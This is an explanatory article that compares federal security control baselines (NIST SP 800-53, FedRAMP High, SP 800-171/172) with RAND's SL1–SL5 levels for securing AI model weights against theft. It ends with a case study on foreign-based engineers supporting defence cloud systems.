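# How NIST SP 800-53 baselines compare with security levels for AI model weights

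## Two ways of grading security: control baselines and attacker levels

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer and without paying to train it. The research organization RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which such models process text). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights.

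In the United States, two scales help in judging whether a computer system is secure enough to hold AI model weights. Federal agencies use the older one, which judges systems by sets of safeguards from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Cloud companies that want federal customers go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has its own version of those sets. FedRAMP High is the strictest of them for unclassified systems. The newer scale, from RAND, has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest class of attacker that a system could probably thwart.

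An AI company that sells to the government may well have a federal security grade, but someone worried that a foreign intelligence service will steal its model weights will want to know its RAND grade. There is no known official table for converting one into the other, so any claim that FedRAMP High amounts to SL2 or SL3 is a judgement.

### From impact category to baseline

To choose a federal baseline, an agency first rates the potential impact of losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in a system. Under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, it rates each of the three as low, moderate or high. "Impact" means harm to individuals or to the organization's mission, assets, legal duties and daily functions. Under FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings then becomes the level of the whole system, according to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification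 Class*. FedRAMP's *Important Considerations* describes the low level as one where a loss would have only limited adverse effects.

Because of the highest-rating rule, an outsider can't tell from a High label alone whether a system's data are sensitive. If a system's failure would halt an emergency service, the system is rated High for availability alone, even if its data are not sensitive.

The impact level then determines the baseline. SP 800-53 groups its safeguards, called controls, into families such as access control (AC) and personnel security (PS). Many controls have enhancements that strengthen them. For example, AC-2(7) is the seventh enhancement of the second control in the access control family. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) defines a security baseline of controls from this catalogue for each impact level, plus a privacy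 baseline that applies at every level. Federal systems must implement a minimum set of these controls, while private organizations may adopt the baselines. National security systems fall under separate instructions.

NIST describes a baseline as a starting point. After selecting one, the organization tailors the controls to its mission, its operating environment and "specific and credible threat information". The low, moderate and high baselines do not specify an attacker, so an organization that wants to account for a particular one has to do so during tailoring.

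Many controls also contain parameters, which are blanks for the organization to fill in. PS-6, for example, requires an organization to review its access agreements at an "organization-defined frequency", which could be every month or once a decade. Two systems with the same baseline can therefore differ a good deal in practice.

FedRAMP adds its own controls to NIST's selection. Two reference sites that reproduce the NIST tables, myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* and cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, put NIST's High baseline at 370 controls and enhancements. FedRAMP (2026) gives no totals for its current lists, but readers can count the entries.

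| Impact level | NIST baseline | FedRAMP tier (2026 name) | FedRAMP list, by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | Class B | 155 |
| Moderate | 287 | Class C | 322 |
| High | 370 | Class D | 409 |

*FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, gives roughly 156, 323 and 410 controls, one more at each tier than the current lists. The extra control is probably CA-5, which covers plans for fixing known weaknesses and is missing from the current lists.

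FedRAMP's High list is 39 entries longer than NIST's. Access control grows from 46 to 50 entries, and the additions include AC-2(7), on privileged accounts, and AC-2(9), on shared accounts. Audit grows from 25 to 27, while awareness and training stays at six.

These totals are a poor guide to how well a system resists theft. Of the 409 entries, 35 concern contingency planning, such as alternate processing sites and spare telecommunications, and a few more deal with fire, water damage and emergency lighting. These controls are sensible for a service that must stay up, but very few of them would stop somebody from copying a file. Other entries address theft directly. SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", appears only in the High list, and SI-4(18), on analysing traffic for covert exfiltration, appears in the Moderate and High lists.

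### One control, from catalogue text to parameter

What PS-3, personnel screening, requires can depend heavily on details the organization fills in. The catalogue text, as reproduced in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, requires the organization to screen individuals before authorizing their access to the system, then rescreen them under conditions and at a frequency that it defines. The control is in all three FedRAMP lists above, but its text does not specify what a screening should look for.

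Until this year, FedRAMP filled in the second part itself. Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)* preserves the value for the High baseline. That value required reinvestigation in the fifth year for holders of a top secret clearance, the tenth for secret, and the fifteenth for confidential. It also required reinvestigation in the fifth year for moderate-risk law enforcement positions and for positions at the high-impact public trust level. It required no reinvestigation for other moderate-risk positions or for any low-risk positions.

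That schedule followed the government's own categories of clearance and public trust. Even at FedRAMP's strictest tier, a cloud company engineer who held no clearance and whose job the company had designated as moderate-risk could pass one screening on arrival and never face another.

In June 2026 FedRAMP withdrew even this. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced the removal of the "vast majority" of the parameter values FedRAMP had assigned, along with nearly all of its additional guidance on controls. ("Rev5" is the certification route that uses Revision 5 of SP 800-53.) The personnel page now marks PS-3 as having no FedRAMP value. Providers must still fill in every parameter and document their choices in a file, the Security Decision Record, for FedRAMP and the agencies to review, but there is no longer a common minimum. On a plain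 reading, a company that rescreens its staff every year and one that rescreens them only after an arrest can both satisfy PS-3, unless a reviewer objects.

FedRAMP gave two reasons. The first was that most of the old values came from standards that the defence and homeland security departments had agreed before they used commercial clouds. The second was that providers treat a minimum as a maximum. If the value is 30 days, they aim for 30 days, even if their commercial service does the same job daily. FedRAMP said that almost no provider tried to exceed the assigned values in its security plan.

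RAND had weighed the same trade-off two years earlier. It warned that an overly prescriptive framework can shift an organization's attention from its real needs to a checklist. But it also warned that organizations that set their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security, and for model weights this danger seems larger. RAND thought such differences were reasonable where a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem where a breach would hurt everyone else. The ceiling argument is strongest for tasks like patching, where ordinary commercial practice may already be stricter than the government's number. It is weaker for rescreening staff, where a provider has an obvious reason to choose the cheaper interval.

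Both regimes are in use for now. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and services that already hold a Rev5 certification must switch at their first independent assessment after that date. FedRAMP will not accept new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

### What a FedRAMP class certifies

The same rules replaced the older tier labels, which came from FIPS 199, with Certification Classes A, B, C and D (FedRAMP, *Changelog*, 2026). FedRAMP's table sets Class D beside High, so Class D is the former High as far as the lists of controls go. Class A is a new entry tier for pilots and uses of negligible risk. The top tier is still commonly called "FedRAMP High".

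The agencies' own impact levels have not changed, and FedRAMP tells agencies not to treat its classes as one-for-one replacements. An impact level applies to an agency's system and information, while a class applies to a cloud service. A class does not by itself authorize an agency to use the service. After FedRAMP certifies the service, each agency decides whether to use it in its own system. FedRAMP presumes that Class D is adequate for most agency systems at any impact level, but not for systems that process classified information.

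FedRAMP states that its classes indicate "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security or protection provided". Assurance here means evidence, specifically the amount, frequency and quality of the information a provider commits to giving agencies. FedRAMP adds that some services with world-class security will pay only for Class A or B because they want to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones.

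FedRAMP 20x, the automated route that is to replace Rev5, makes the idea concrete. It drops the long list of controls in favour of Key Security Indicators, which providers check by machine. A Class C provider must check each indicator by at least two automated methods and supply six months of past results. A Class D provider needs four methods and 18 months. The difference lies in the amount of proof. (Class D on this route is still to come: FedScoop reported a pilot for the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027, which means between October 2026 and March 2027.)

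The disclaimer is less convincing on the Rev5 route. Class D requires 87 more controls and enhancements than Class C, and some, such as SC-7(10), are clearly protective. A Rev5 Class D certificate can fairly be read as showing that a provider has committed to a longer list of safeguards and documented them for review. It does not rank the provider's security above that of a Class B service or specify an attacker that the service could withstand.

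### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND started with attackers. It interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. With their help, it sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes combine an attacker's funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access into one scale, and each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it. RAND presents the classes as thresholds along a continuum. Each security level corresponds to one class.

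| Level | Attackers it should probably thwart | Operations that RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Many hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers whose attacks have no particular target |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Many professional individual hackers; capable groups, when the target is a low priority for them |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
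| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies; the top nations can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | Rare state operations with immense resources and dedicated teams that tailor their research to one target |

The table includes insiders only from OC3 up, so a system can meet SL2 and still be unprotected against its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for an SL2 system. OC4 and OC5 differ more in how badly the attacker wants the weights than in who the attacker is, since the same intelligence service can mount either kind of operation.

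RAND then listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar kinds of digital intrusion: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four cover eavesdropping and other unusual access to data, physical intrusion (including a military takeover), supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which means bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that the vector had been used, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret.

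Each vector then received a feasibility score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. The score estimates the chance that a single operation of that class could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security, roughly SL1. If a vector is meant to defeat a particular defence, the score assumes that defence is in place. An attack succeeds if it makes real progress toward the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. For a mixed class such as OC3, the score is for the member best at that attack.

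A measure that guards against a given attack vector goes into the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. If an attack scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but 3 for OC4, the measure against it belongs in SL4, and a company aiming only for SL3 can leave it out. Eight of the 38 vectors are out of reach for the three lower classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks, which read secrets from a machine's electromagnetic and other emissions, first appears at SL4.

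The result is a benchmark for each level, which lists the measures RAND estimates to be the minimum and includes all those from the levels below. RAND adjusted the lists with the experts over several rounds, partly to build in overlapping layers of defence, rather than applying the rule mechanically. It says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The experts mostly agreed on their scores for ordinary hacking, but their answers varied a great deal on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and side channels. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker attackers. The estimates for the upper levels are therefore the least reliable, and those levels matter most for the theft of weights by a state. RAND thought the scores could plausibly be too low, since many of the national security experts told it that the vast majority of the highly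 resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Harm on one scale, attackers on the other

An impact category measures the harm a loss would cause, while a security level measures how capable an attacker the system could stop. The two often rise together because valuable things attract capable thieves, but neither method links them. For example, a payroll system may be rated High even though no foreign intelligence service is interested in it.

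The two systems also differ in whose harm they count. FedRAMP describes the impact level in terms of what could happen to the agency. If someone stole the weights of a frontier model that an agency uses to draft routine letters, the letters would be no worse and the agency's own data might be safe, but the thief would have the model without any of its developer's restrictions. An honest FIPS 199 rating of the letter-writing system could still be low, even though RAND treats the theft of such a model as a matter of public safety and national security.

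The scales also differ in what they protect. RAND's benchmarks address only theft, copying or mimicry of the weights, whereas a federal baseline must also keep systems accurate and running. These aims sometimes conflict. For example, CP-9(5), in the High list, calls for transferring backups to an alternate storage site. This is prudent for a payroll database, but with model weights it creates another copy to guard, and RAND counts additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among its attack vectors. The High list also includes encrypting backups, under CP-9(8), which reduces the problem without removing it.

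Although the grades themselves cannot be compared, individual measures can, because RAND's benchmarks are also lists of measures, and many of those measures closely resemble controls in SP 800-53. Least privilege and multifactor authentication appear at SL1, and FedRAMP High requires both, under AC-6 and IA-2(1). SL3 cites federal standards by name (SP 800-171 and the Pentagon's CMMC programme). Even a perfect match would not show that a system can withstand the attackers at a given level, because RAND offers its benchmarks as estimated minimums and has never claimed that meeting one is enough.

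### Four kinds of shortfall

Where a federal baseline falls short of what RAND's attackers demand, it can do so in four ways, and each needs a different repair.

An *unselected control* is in the catalogue but in no baseline. One example is PS-3(4), which requires an organization to verify that people with access to certain information meet citizenship requirements. None of FedRAMP's classes includes it, so a provider can reach Class D without it. FedRAMP has a much weaker rule in its guidance on PS-7. Providers must document any nationality requirements for their account types or declare that they have none. An agency can add PS-3(4) by tailoring, but only if it recognizes the need.

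With an *open parameter*, the baseline includes the control, but the control's parameter has a weak value or no common value. PS-3 has had both problems. Under the old FedRAMP value, many staff never faced rescreening, and under the new rules, each provider sets its own value. The fix is to set a strong value and hold the provider to it.

A *missing control* has no counterpart in the catalogue. For example, RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Frontier models are terabytes in size, so a tight limit could make theft very slow even if the attacker controlled the software. Judging by its title, the nearest entry in the High list is SC-7(10), which names the goal of preventing exfiltration but not hardware that limits the transfer rate. Classing the rate limit as missing is a judgement, and a generous assessor might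 decide that a general control covers it. Filling the gap requires new text, which the SL5 Task Force has written in its draft SL5 Standard, an extension of SP 800-53.

The remaining case is the *untested control*, which is in the baseline with a sound value but which nobody has tried against the attacker in question. FedRAMP High requires penetration testing by an independent team and red team exercises, in which testers play the part of an attacker (CA-8, with its first two enhancements), but it does not specify which attacker. RAND's SL3 benchmark is more demanding. It calls for an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and a brief that includes insiders. FedRAMP's own part in a Rev5 certification is lighter still. An earlier FedRAMP proposal for the certification labels described it as a point-in-time assessment "based primarily on a review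 of filed paperwork". Such a review can establish that a safeguard exists and is properly described, but only a trial of comparable strength, or a real attack, can show whether it would hold against an OC4 operation.

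## What RAND's own levels take from federal standards

RAND defined its levels by attackers, but it based its benchmarks partly on federal standards. The clearest case is SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Under the heading "Standard Compliance" in the SL3 benchmark, RAND lists implementing the measures in NIST's SP 800-171 or an equivalent and, as a future step, those in Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0, the Defense Department's scheme for its contractors. Both standards are derived from SP 800-53, so they allow a fairly direct comparison with the federal baselines.

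### How SP 800-171 derives from the Moderate baseline

SP 800-171 is for companies and other non-federal organizations that keep the government's controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own systems. CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to protect.

Ross and Pillitteri (2025) explain in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, a draft of the companion publication SP 800-172, that federal rules rate the confidentiality impact of CUI as at least moderate. NIST therefore starts from the Moderate baseline in SP 800-53B, removes some of the controls, and turns the rest into requirements that agencies can write into contracts.

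The draft also shows some of what NIST removed, because SP 800-172 includes 17 of the removed controls as optional extras. A few, such as protection against denial-of-service attacks (SC-5), have little to do with secrecy. Others could matter a good deal for guarding model weights. For example, SI-7 covers checks for unauthorized changes to software and firmware, and an intruder might well make such changes while trying to reach the weights.

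SP 800-171 is a trimmed version of a baseline less demanding than High. A company that has fully implemented the High baseline should therefore already have nearly everything in SP 800-171 and need little extra work for the first of the two SL3 entries.

The edition of SP 800-171 also matters. RAND cited Revision 2, but NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May 2024. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Final Version of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3*, the Defense Department was not requiring contractors to use the new revision at that time. NIST lists "organization-defined parameters" among the major changes in Revision 3. These are blanks like those in SP 800-53, so two companies that follow Revision 3 may fill them in quite differently.

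### What SP 800-172 adds against advanced attackers

SP 800-172 supplements SP 800-171 for CUI that belongs to a critical programme or a high-value asset. NIST released the current edition on 13 May 2026 to replace the one from February 2021. NIST numbered the new edition Revision 3 only to match SP 800-171.

Unlike the baselines, SP 800-172 is designed to counter a particular kind of attacker, the advanced persistent threat (APT). Ross and Pillitteri define an APT as an adversary with the expertise and resources to attack in several ways, including by cyber and physical means and by deception. It pursues its goals repeatedly over a long period and adapts when defenders resist. Ross and Pillitteri assume in their draft that such an attacker may get in despite the best safeguards, so in addition to requirements for keeping it out, they include others for limiting the damage or helping the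 organization keep operating during an attack.

The draft's summary table contains 102 requirements. Of these, 54 strengthen something in SP 800-171, 17 restore the removed controls, and 31 have no direct counterpart there. One requirement is dual authorization, where two people must approve a sensitive command before it runs. Another is the use of decoys, systems set up to be attacked so that defenders can detect and study intruders. Others cover threat hunting, a security operations centre, and "tainting", which means planting hidden features in data that alert the owner if someone takes it.

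Several SP 800-172 requirements closely resemble parts of the SL3 benchmark, which includes multiparty authorization and honeypots (decoys). SP 800-172 is therefore a better guide to SL3 than SP 800-171 is. But a company's statement that it follows SP 800-172 may mean very little, because Pillitteri and Ross (2026) do not expect agencies to select every requirement in the final version, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, and an agency might choose ten or ninety. The draft also contained no guidance on which attack scenarios would justify choosing them.

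CMMC Level 3 requires some defence contractors to meet selected requirements from SP 800-172 and undergo a formal assessment. The Defense Department was still defining the Level 3 requirements when RAND wrote its benchmarks. The law firm Wiley's alert *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) advised contractors to plan for the new edition of SP 800-172 before the department adopts it into CMMC. As of May 2026, then, the certification did not yet include the newest requirements for defending against advanced attackers.

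The Defense Department intends Level 3 to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) from advanced persistent threats (APTs), a term that normally includes state hacking groups. But RAND expected it to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors", such as organized crime groups, and put it in SL3, below the levels designed for states.

### Why compliance is only a part of SL3

The summary table for SL3 adds 40 measures to those inherited from SL1 and SL2, counting an entry with several sub-points as one. Two of the 40 name SP 800-171 and CMMC. Many of the others would not appear in any general standard for contractors, such as a limit on how many queries a customer can send to a model with the same credentials. A company could get a perfect score on an SP 800-171 assessment and still let every researcher copy the weights to a new server.

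Some SP 800-171 requirements match measures from levels below SL3, and RAND notes that a company needs these against weaker attackers too. Much of SP 800-171 is ordinary good practice of this kind, so compliance with it is partly evidence of meeting SL1 and SL2.

Meeting the other 38 entries wouldn't prove that a company had reached SL3 either, because RAND offers its benchmarks as estimated minimums, not as a compliance regime. They are more useful for finding failures. A company that misses many entries probably falls short of the level, but one that misses a single entry may have reached the same goal in another way.

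### FedRAMP High in SL4 and Top Secret protection in SL5

In the SL4 benchmark's entries on risk and security assessment, RAND asks the company to implement controls "commensurate with what is required by FedRAMP High", but says it need not obtain the certification. This is the closest the benchmarks come to linking the two scales. FedRAMP High's controls alone do not meet the SL4 benchmark, which also requires the other 40 measures that SL4 adds and everything from SL1 to SL3.

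That entry does not show that FedRAMP High amounts to SL4, though someone who reads only that entry could easily conclude that it does. The same reasoning would wrongly equate SP 800-171 with SL3 and imply that a trimmed Moderate baseline would stop the world's best-known criminal hackers.

The entry's phrase "what is required by FedRAMP High" also describes a less definite level of security than it did when the benchmark came out, because FedRAMP withdrew most of its parameter values in June 2026. RAND's footnote cites a FedRAMP post from 2017.

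At SL5, any system that contains or can access the weights needs protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the government's category for some of its most closely held intelligence. RAND refers to the specifications for the secure rooms where people handle such information, but again says that government accreditation is unnecessary. It also cites CMMC's measures but says the accompanying assessment is unnecessary.

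All the levels also borrow smaller pieces from federal sources. SL2 includes NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. SL4 takes part of its staff screening from the programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. SL1 to SL4 require successively higher stages of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's "zero trust" model, in which a system does not trust a user or device merely for being inside the network. SL5 cites "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic hardware and software, which appears to be a mistake because that standard has only four levels.

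### Fifteen measures compared with the High baseline

The measures that RAND spells out are more informative than the standards it names. The table below lists 15 of RAND's measures with the nearest SP 800-53 control, whether the High baselines include it, and the main kind of shortfall. The matches and shortfalls are judgements, and another assessor might choose a different control for several rows. The NIST column refers to the current baseline selection, which NIST left unchanged when it updated the catalogue to release 5.2.0.

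| Level | Measure in the benchmark | Nearest control | In NIST High? | In FedRAMP High? | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Keep all encryption keys in a key management system | SC-12 | Yes | Yes | Open parameter |
| SL2 | Find and regulate copies of the weights across the network | CM-12(1) | Yes | Yes | Open parameter |
| SL3 | Require two people to approve changes to sensitive code | CM-5(4) | No | No | Unselected control |
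| SL3 | Let staff use the weights only through interfaces that resist copying | AC-6 | Yes | Yes | Missing control |
| SL3 | Compare software frequently with a trusted master copy | SI-7(1) | Yes | Yes | Open parameter |
| SL3 | Hire an elite, well-funded external red team | CA-8(2) | No | Yes | Untested control |
| SL3 | Place honeypots | SC-26 | No | No | Unselected control |
| SL4 | Store weights on physically separate systems | SC-7(21) | Yes | Yes | Open parameter |
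| SL4 | Limit the output rate in hardware | SC-7(10) | No | Yes | Missing control |
| SL4 | Protect weights in use with confidential computing | SC-39(1) | No | No | Missing control |
| SL4 | Make monitoring logs uneditable at the hardware level | AU-9(1) | No | No | Unselected control |
| SL4 | Protect against the simplest TEMPEST attacks | PE-19 | No | No | Unselected control |
| SL4 | Run only approved applications | CM-7(5) | Yes | Yes | Open parameter |
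| SL5 | Physically remove or disable ports, antennae and similar parts | SC-41 | No | No | Unselected control |
| SL5 | Formally verify key hardware | SA-17(3) | No | No | Unselected control |

Six of the 15 nearest controls are in NIST High and eight are in FedRAMP High. Even when a baseline includes a control, the company may have to do more than the baseline requires.

Open parameters account for five rows. CM-12(1), for instance, requires an organization to use automated tools to locate the types of information it specifies. An organization that specifies customer records but not model weights can satisfy the control without searching for stray copies of the model. Similarly, SC-7(21) requires the organization to isolate components it chooses, but doesn't require a separate machine for the weights.

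RAND's levels set deadlines for installing security updates, while the federal baselines let each organization set its own. SL2 requires updates within seven days on staff devices and 21 days on production systems. For critical updates, SL3 shortens these limits to two and seven days. The corresponding federal control, SI-2, is in every baseline, but a company could meet it with a 30-day deadline, which is too long for SL2 or SL3.

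The gaps in the six rows marked as unselected are the easiest to close in a written standard, because NIST has already written the text. The 2025 draft of SP 800-172 included three of the six measures, namely dual authorization for system changes, decoys, and the removal of ports and devices. It had no requirement that matched the other three (uneditable logs, TEMPEST and formally verified hardware).

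These controls differ in value. RAND reports that honeypots are controversial and that many experts consider them ineffective, so leaving SC-26 out of a baseline may matter little. Leaving out dual authorization seems more serious, because an attacker who takes over one engineer's account may then be able to change the code that guards the weights before anyone else reviews the change.

### Measures with no real federal counterpart

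The three rows marked as missing depart furthest from the federal approach. At SL3, even people with permission to work with the weights may not read them directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND offers companies three alternatives:

- Staff use a narrow set of functions that the security team has checked. They might, for example, send text to the model and receive its answer.
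- Staff run any code they like in an environment that strictly limits how much data can leave.
- Staff work freely on an isolated network, with all external connections disabled and guards who keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room.

The first alternative is harder than it sounds, because an engineer could extract all the weights by repeatedly running even a function that returns only one chosen weight. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings would break the SL3 rules, because they need full access to the weights.

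The nearest federal control, AC-6 (least privilege), limits people to the access they need for their work. If 400 researchers need to read the weights, AC-6 permits all 400 to do so. The SL3 benchmark changes how people do the work and limits how many can have each kind of access. At most 100 people may run their own code under an output limit, 50 may use the isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of the experts behind the benchmarks thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

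Confidential computing, an SL4 measure, protects the weights while a model is running. Ordinary encryption protects a file on disk or in transit, but the processor must decrypt the file to use it. In confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. RAND calls for the decryption key to be created in that area and never leave it. Only approved code may run there, and it may output nothing except the model's response. SC-39(1), which covers hardware separation between processes, is related but requires much less.

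The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but they disagreed sharply about hardware limits on output. Some thought these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. If the sceptics are right, the High baseline's lack of a hardware limit matters less than it appears to in the table. Its lack of confidential computing is harder to dismiss, although in mid-2024 RAND considered the version for AI chips too immature for production use and included it only "when available".

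### Why SL4 is difficult in a shared cloud

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, many of which put several customers' data on the same equipment. Sharing equipment is compatible with SL2, where a standard cloud provider's data centre meets the requirement for guarded premises. At SL3, the weights must be on machines that the company does not share with other organizations, on a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND gives Amazon's GovCloud as an example of such a network.

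At SL4, a company using the cloud needs at least a separate room for its hardware. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide enough isolation, though a more specialized service might. A provider could therefore implement every control in FedRAMP High, even with stricter parameter values, and still be unable to reach SL4 with its ordinary product, because the building is laid out for shared use.

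Testing also differs at SL4, where the red team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Inside the protected environment, the company also places software that constantly tries to copy itself out and contact the internet. Many Secret and Top Secret networks already run such tests, and one expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred on these networks about 300 times a year. If isolated government networks leak that often, a written description of a company's network boundary is weak evidence that the boundary works.

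### How much of each level the High baseline covers

The next table estimates how much of each benchmark a company would have in place if it implemented the whole FedRAMP High baseline with strict parameter values. The numbers of measures are counts of the entries in RAND's summary tables. The shares are rough judgements.

| Level | Measures added | Share that High covers | Additions that would change the estimate most |
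|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 26 | Nearly all | None of great importance |
| SL2 | 40 | About three-quarters | Rules for every copy of the weights; defences specific to AI models |
| SL3 | 40 | A third to a half | Restricted interfaces; two-person approval; elite red-teaming |
| SL4 | 41 | Less than a quarter | Separate premises; confidential computing; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | 17 | Almost none | A completely isolated network; verified hardware; TS/SCI-equivalent protection |

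SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of established practice, which is what the federal catalogue describes best. The High baseline covers encryption, logging, multifactor authentication, staff training, incident response and supplier reviews. Its main gaps at SL2 are measures specific to AI companies, such as training the model on known attacks, which the SL2 benchmark includes. RAND considers these measures less reliable than most of the others, so their absence should not count too heavily against High.

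From SL3 upwards, more of the benchmark depends on decisions specific to the weights. It also includes requirements for the security team, which grows to at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff at SL3, and to about 100 people at SL4. A control catalogue written for all federal systems could hardly set such figures. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer is supposed to hold even if all the others have failed. SP 800-53 has an enhancement on defence in depth, PL-8(1), but neither High baseline includes it.

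Together, these estimates suggest that a fully implemented High baseline comes close to SL2 and falls well short of SL3. It would probably reach SL2 if the company also applied its controls explicitly to every copy of the weights. With loose parameter values, it might not reach SL2 at all.

The percentages alone are weak evidence of security, because attackers choose the weakest route. RAND notes that investing more against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. A company could have 95 percent of the SL3 measures and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which mattered most, so a count that treats all measures as equal will mislead somewhat.

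High may be closer to good protection against states than the table implies. Some of the experts thought that the SL3 benchmark was already enough to secure a system against every class of attacker, which would make the measures added above SL3 largely unnecessary. Other experts claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, so the comparison with SL2 is the most dependable part of the estimate.

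### What a developer's grade applies to

RAND designed its levels partly for the voluntary safety policies in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. These policies often define their own levels by the attackers that a model should be safe from, so the RAND scale suits them. In 2024, however, RAND found that such policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. If a company promises to reach SL3, an outsider can tell which attackers it aims to stop but would still need to know what it has done to stop them.

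In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the RAND framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They keep the original levels for weights, now labelled WSL1 to WSL5, and add a separate set for know-how, ISL1 to ISL5. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how. They call the framework descriptive, meaning that it estimates what protection against a given attacker would require and leaves the choice of target to the company.

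A FedRAMP authorization is narrower than either. It applies to one cloud service, while the weights of a frontier model may exist in several places. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that other organizations run on their own premises. A developer could offer its model to agencies through a service that meets FedRAMP High while its researchers use the same weights on a cluster that no federal assessor has examined. The authorization would be accurate, and the agencies' data might be safe, but the authorization would not cover the copy on the research cluster. RAND's requirements for SL2 and above apply to all copies. Anyone comparing a developer's federal authorization with a RAND level would first have to establish where all the copies are and which of them the authorized service contains.

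## Insiders: foreign-based engineers on defence cloud systems

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands for them. Microsoft had worked this way for nearly a decade on systems that held the government's most sensitive unclassified data. The case did not concern model weights, but it shows how a provider can hold a top federal authorization while people it has never screened help run the system.

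### How digital escorting worked

When a Microsoft cloud product needed support, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the work. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or reviewing logs, and sent the commands. The escort then copied them into the federal system. One escort told ProPublica that a team of about 50 people at the contractor Insight Global handled hundreds of these interactions with staff in China each month.

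Many escorts could not judge the commands they were entering. An Insight Global job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as "highly preferred" and "nice to have". The company said it assessed candidates' technical skills in interviews and trained those it hired. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, acknowledged that an escort would not recognize a harmful script. He said escorting could not stop a foreign developer from doing bad things but did provide "a recording and a witness".

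ProPublica's evidence shows that the escort arrangement exposed defence systems to attack, but it did not report any theft or any attack carried out through an escort. It noted that such an attack would be hard to detect. Microsoft said that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it also reviewed requests internally and ran automated checks on code. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the model, called the remaining risk minimal.

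### Which rules applied

The systems held "high impact" data. In the Defense Department, this means Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information in commercial clouds. Some of this data directly supports military operations. Microsoft announced its FedRAMP authorization for such data in June 2016 and began using escorts at about the same time.

FedRAMP required cloud companies to show how they would give staff the right access authorizations and background screening. It had no citizenship rule, and PS-3(4), which would add one, is still not in any of its control lists. The Defense Department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to work with its most sensitive data, and its requirements said "No Foreign persons may have such access". Microsoft created the escort arrangement to work within that rule while keeping its global workforce.

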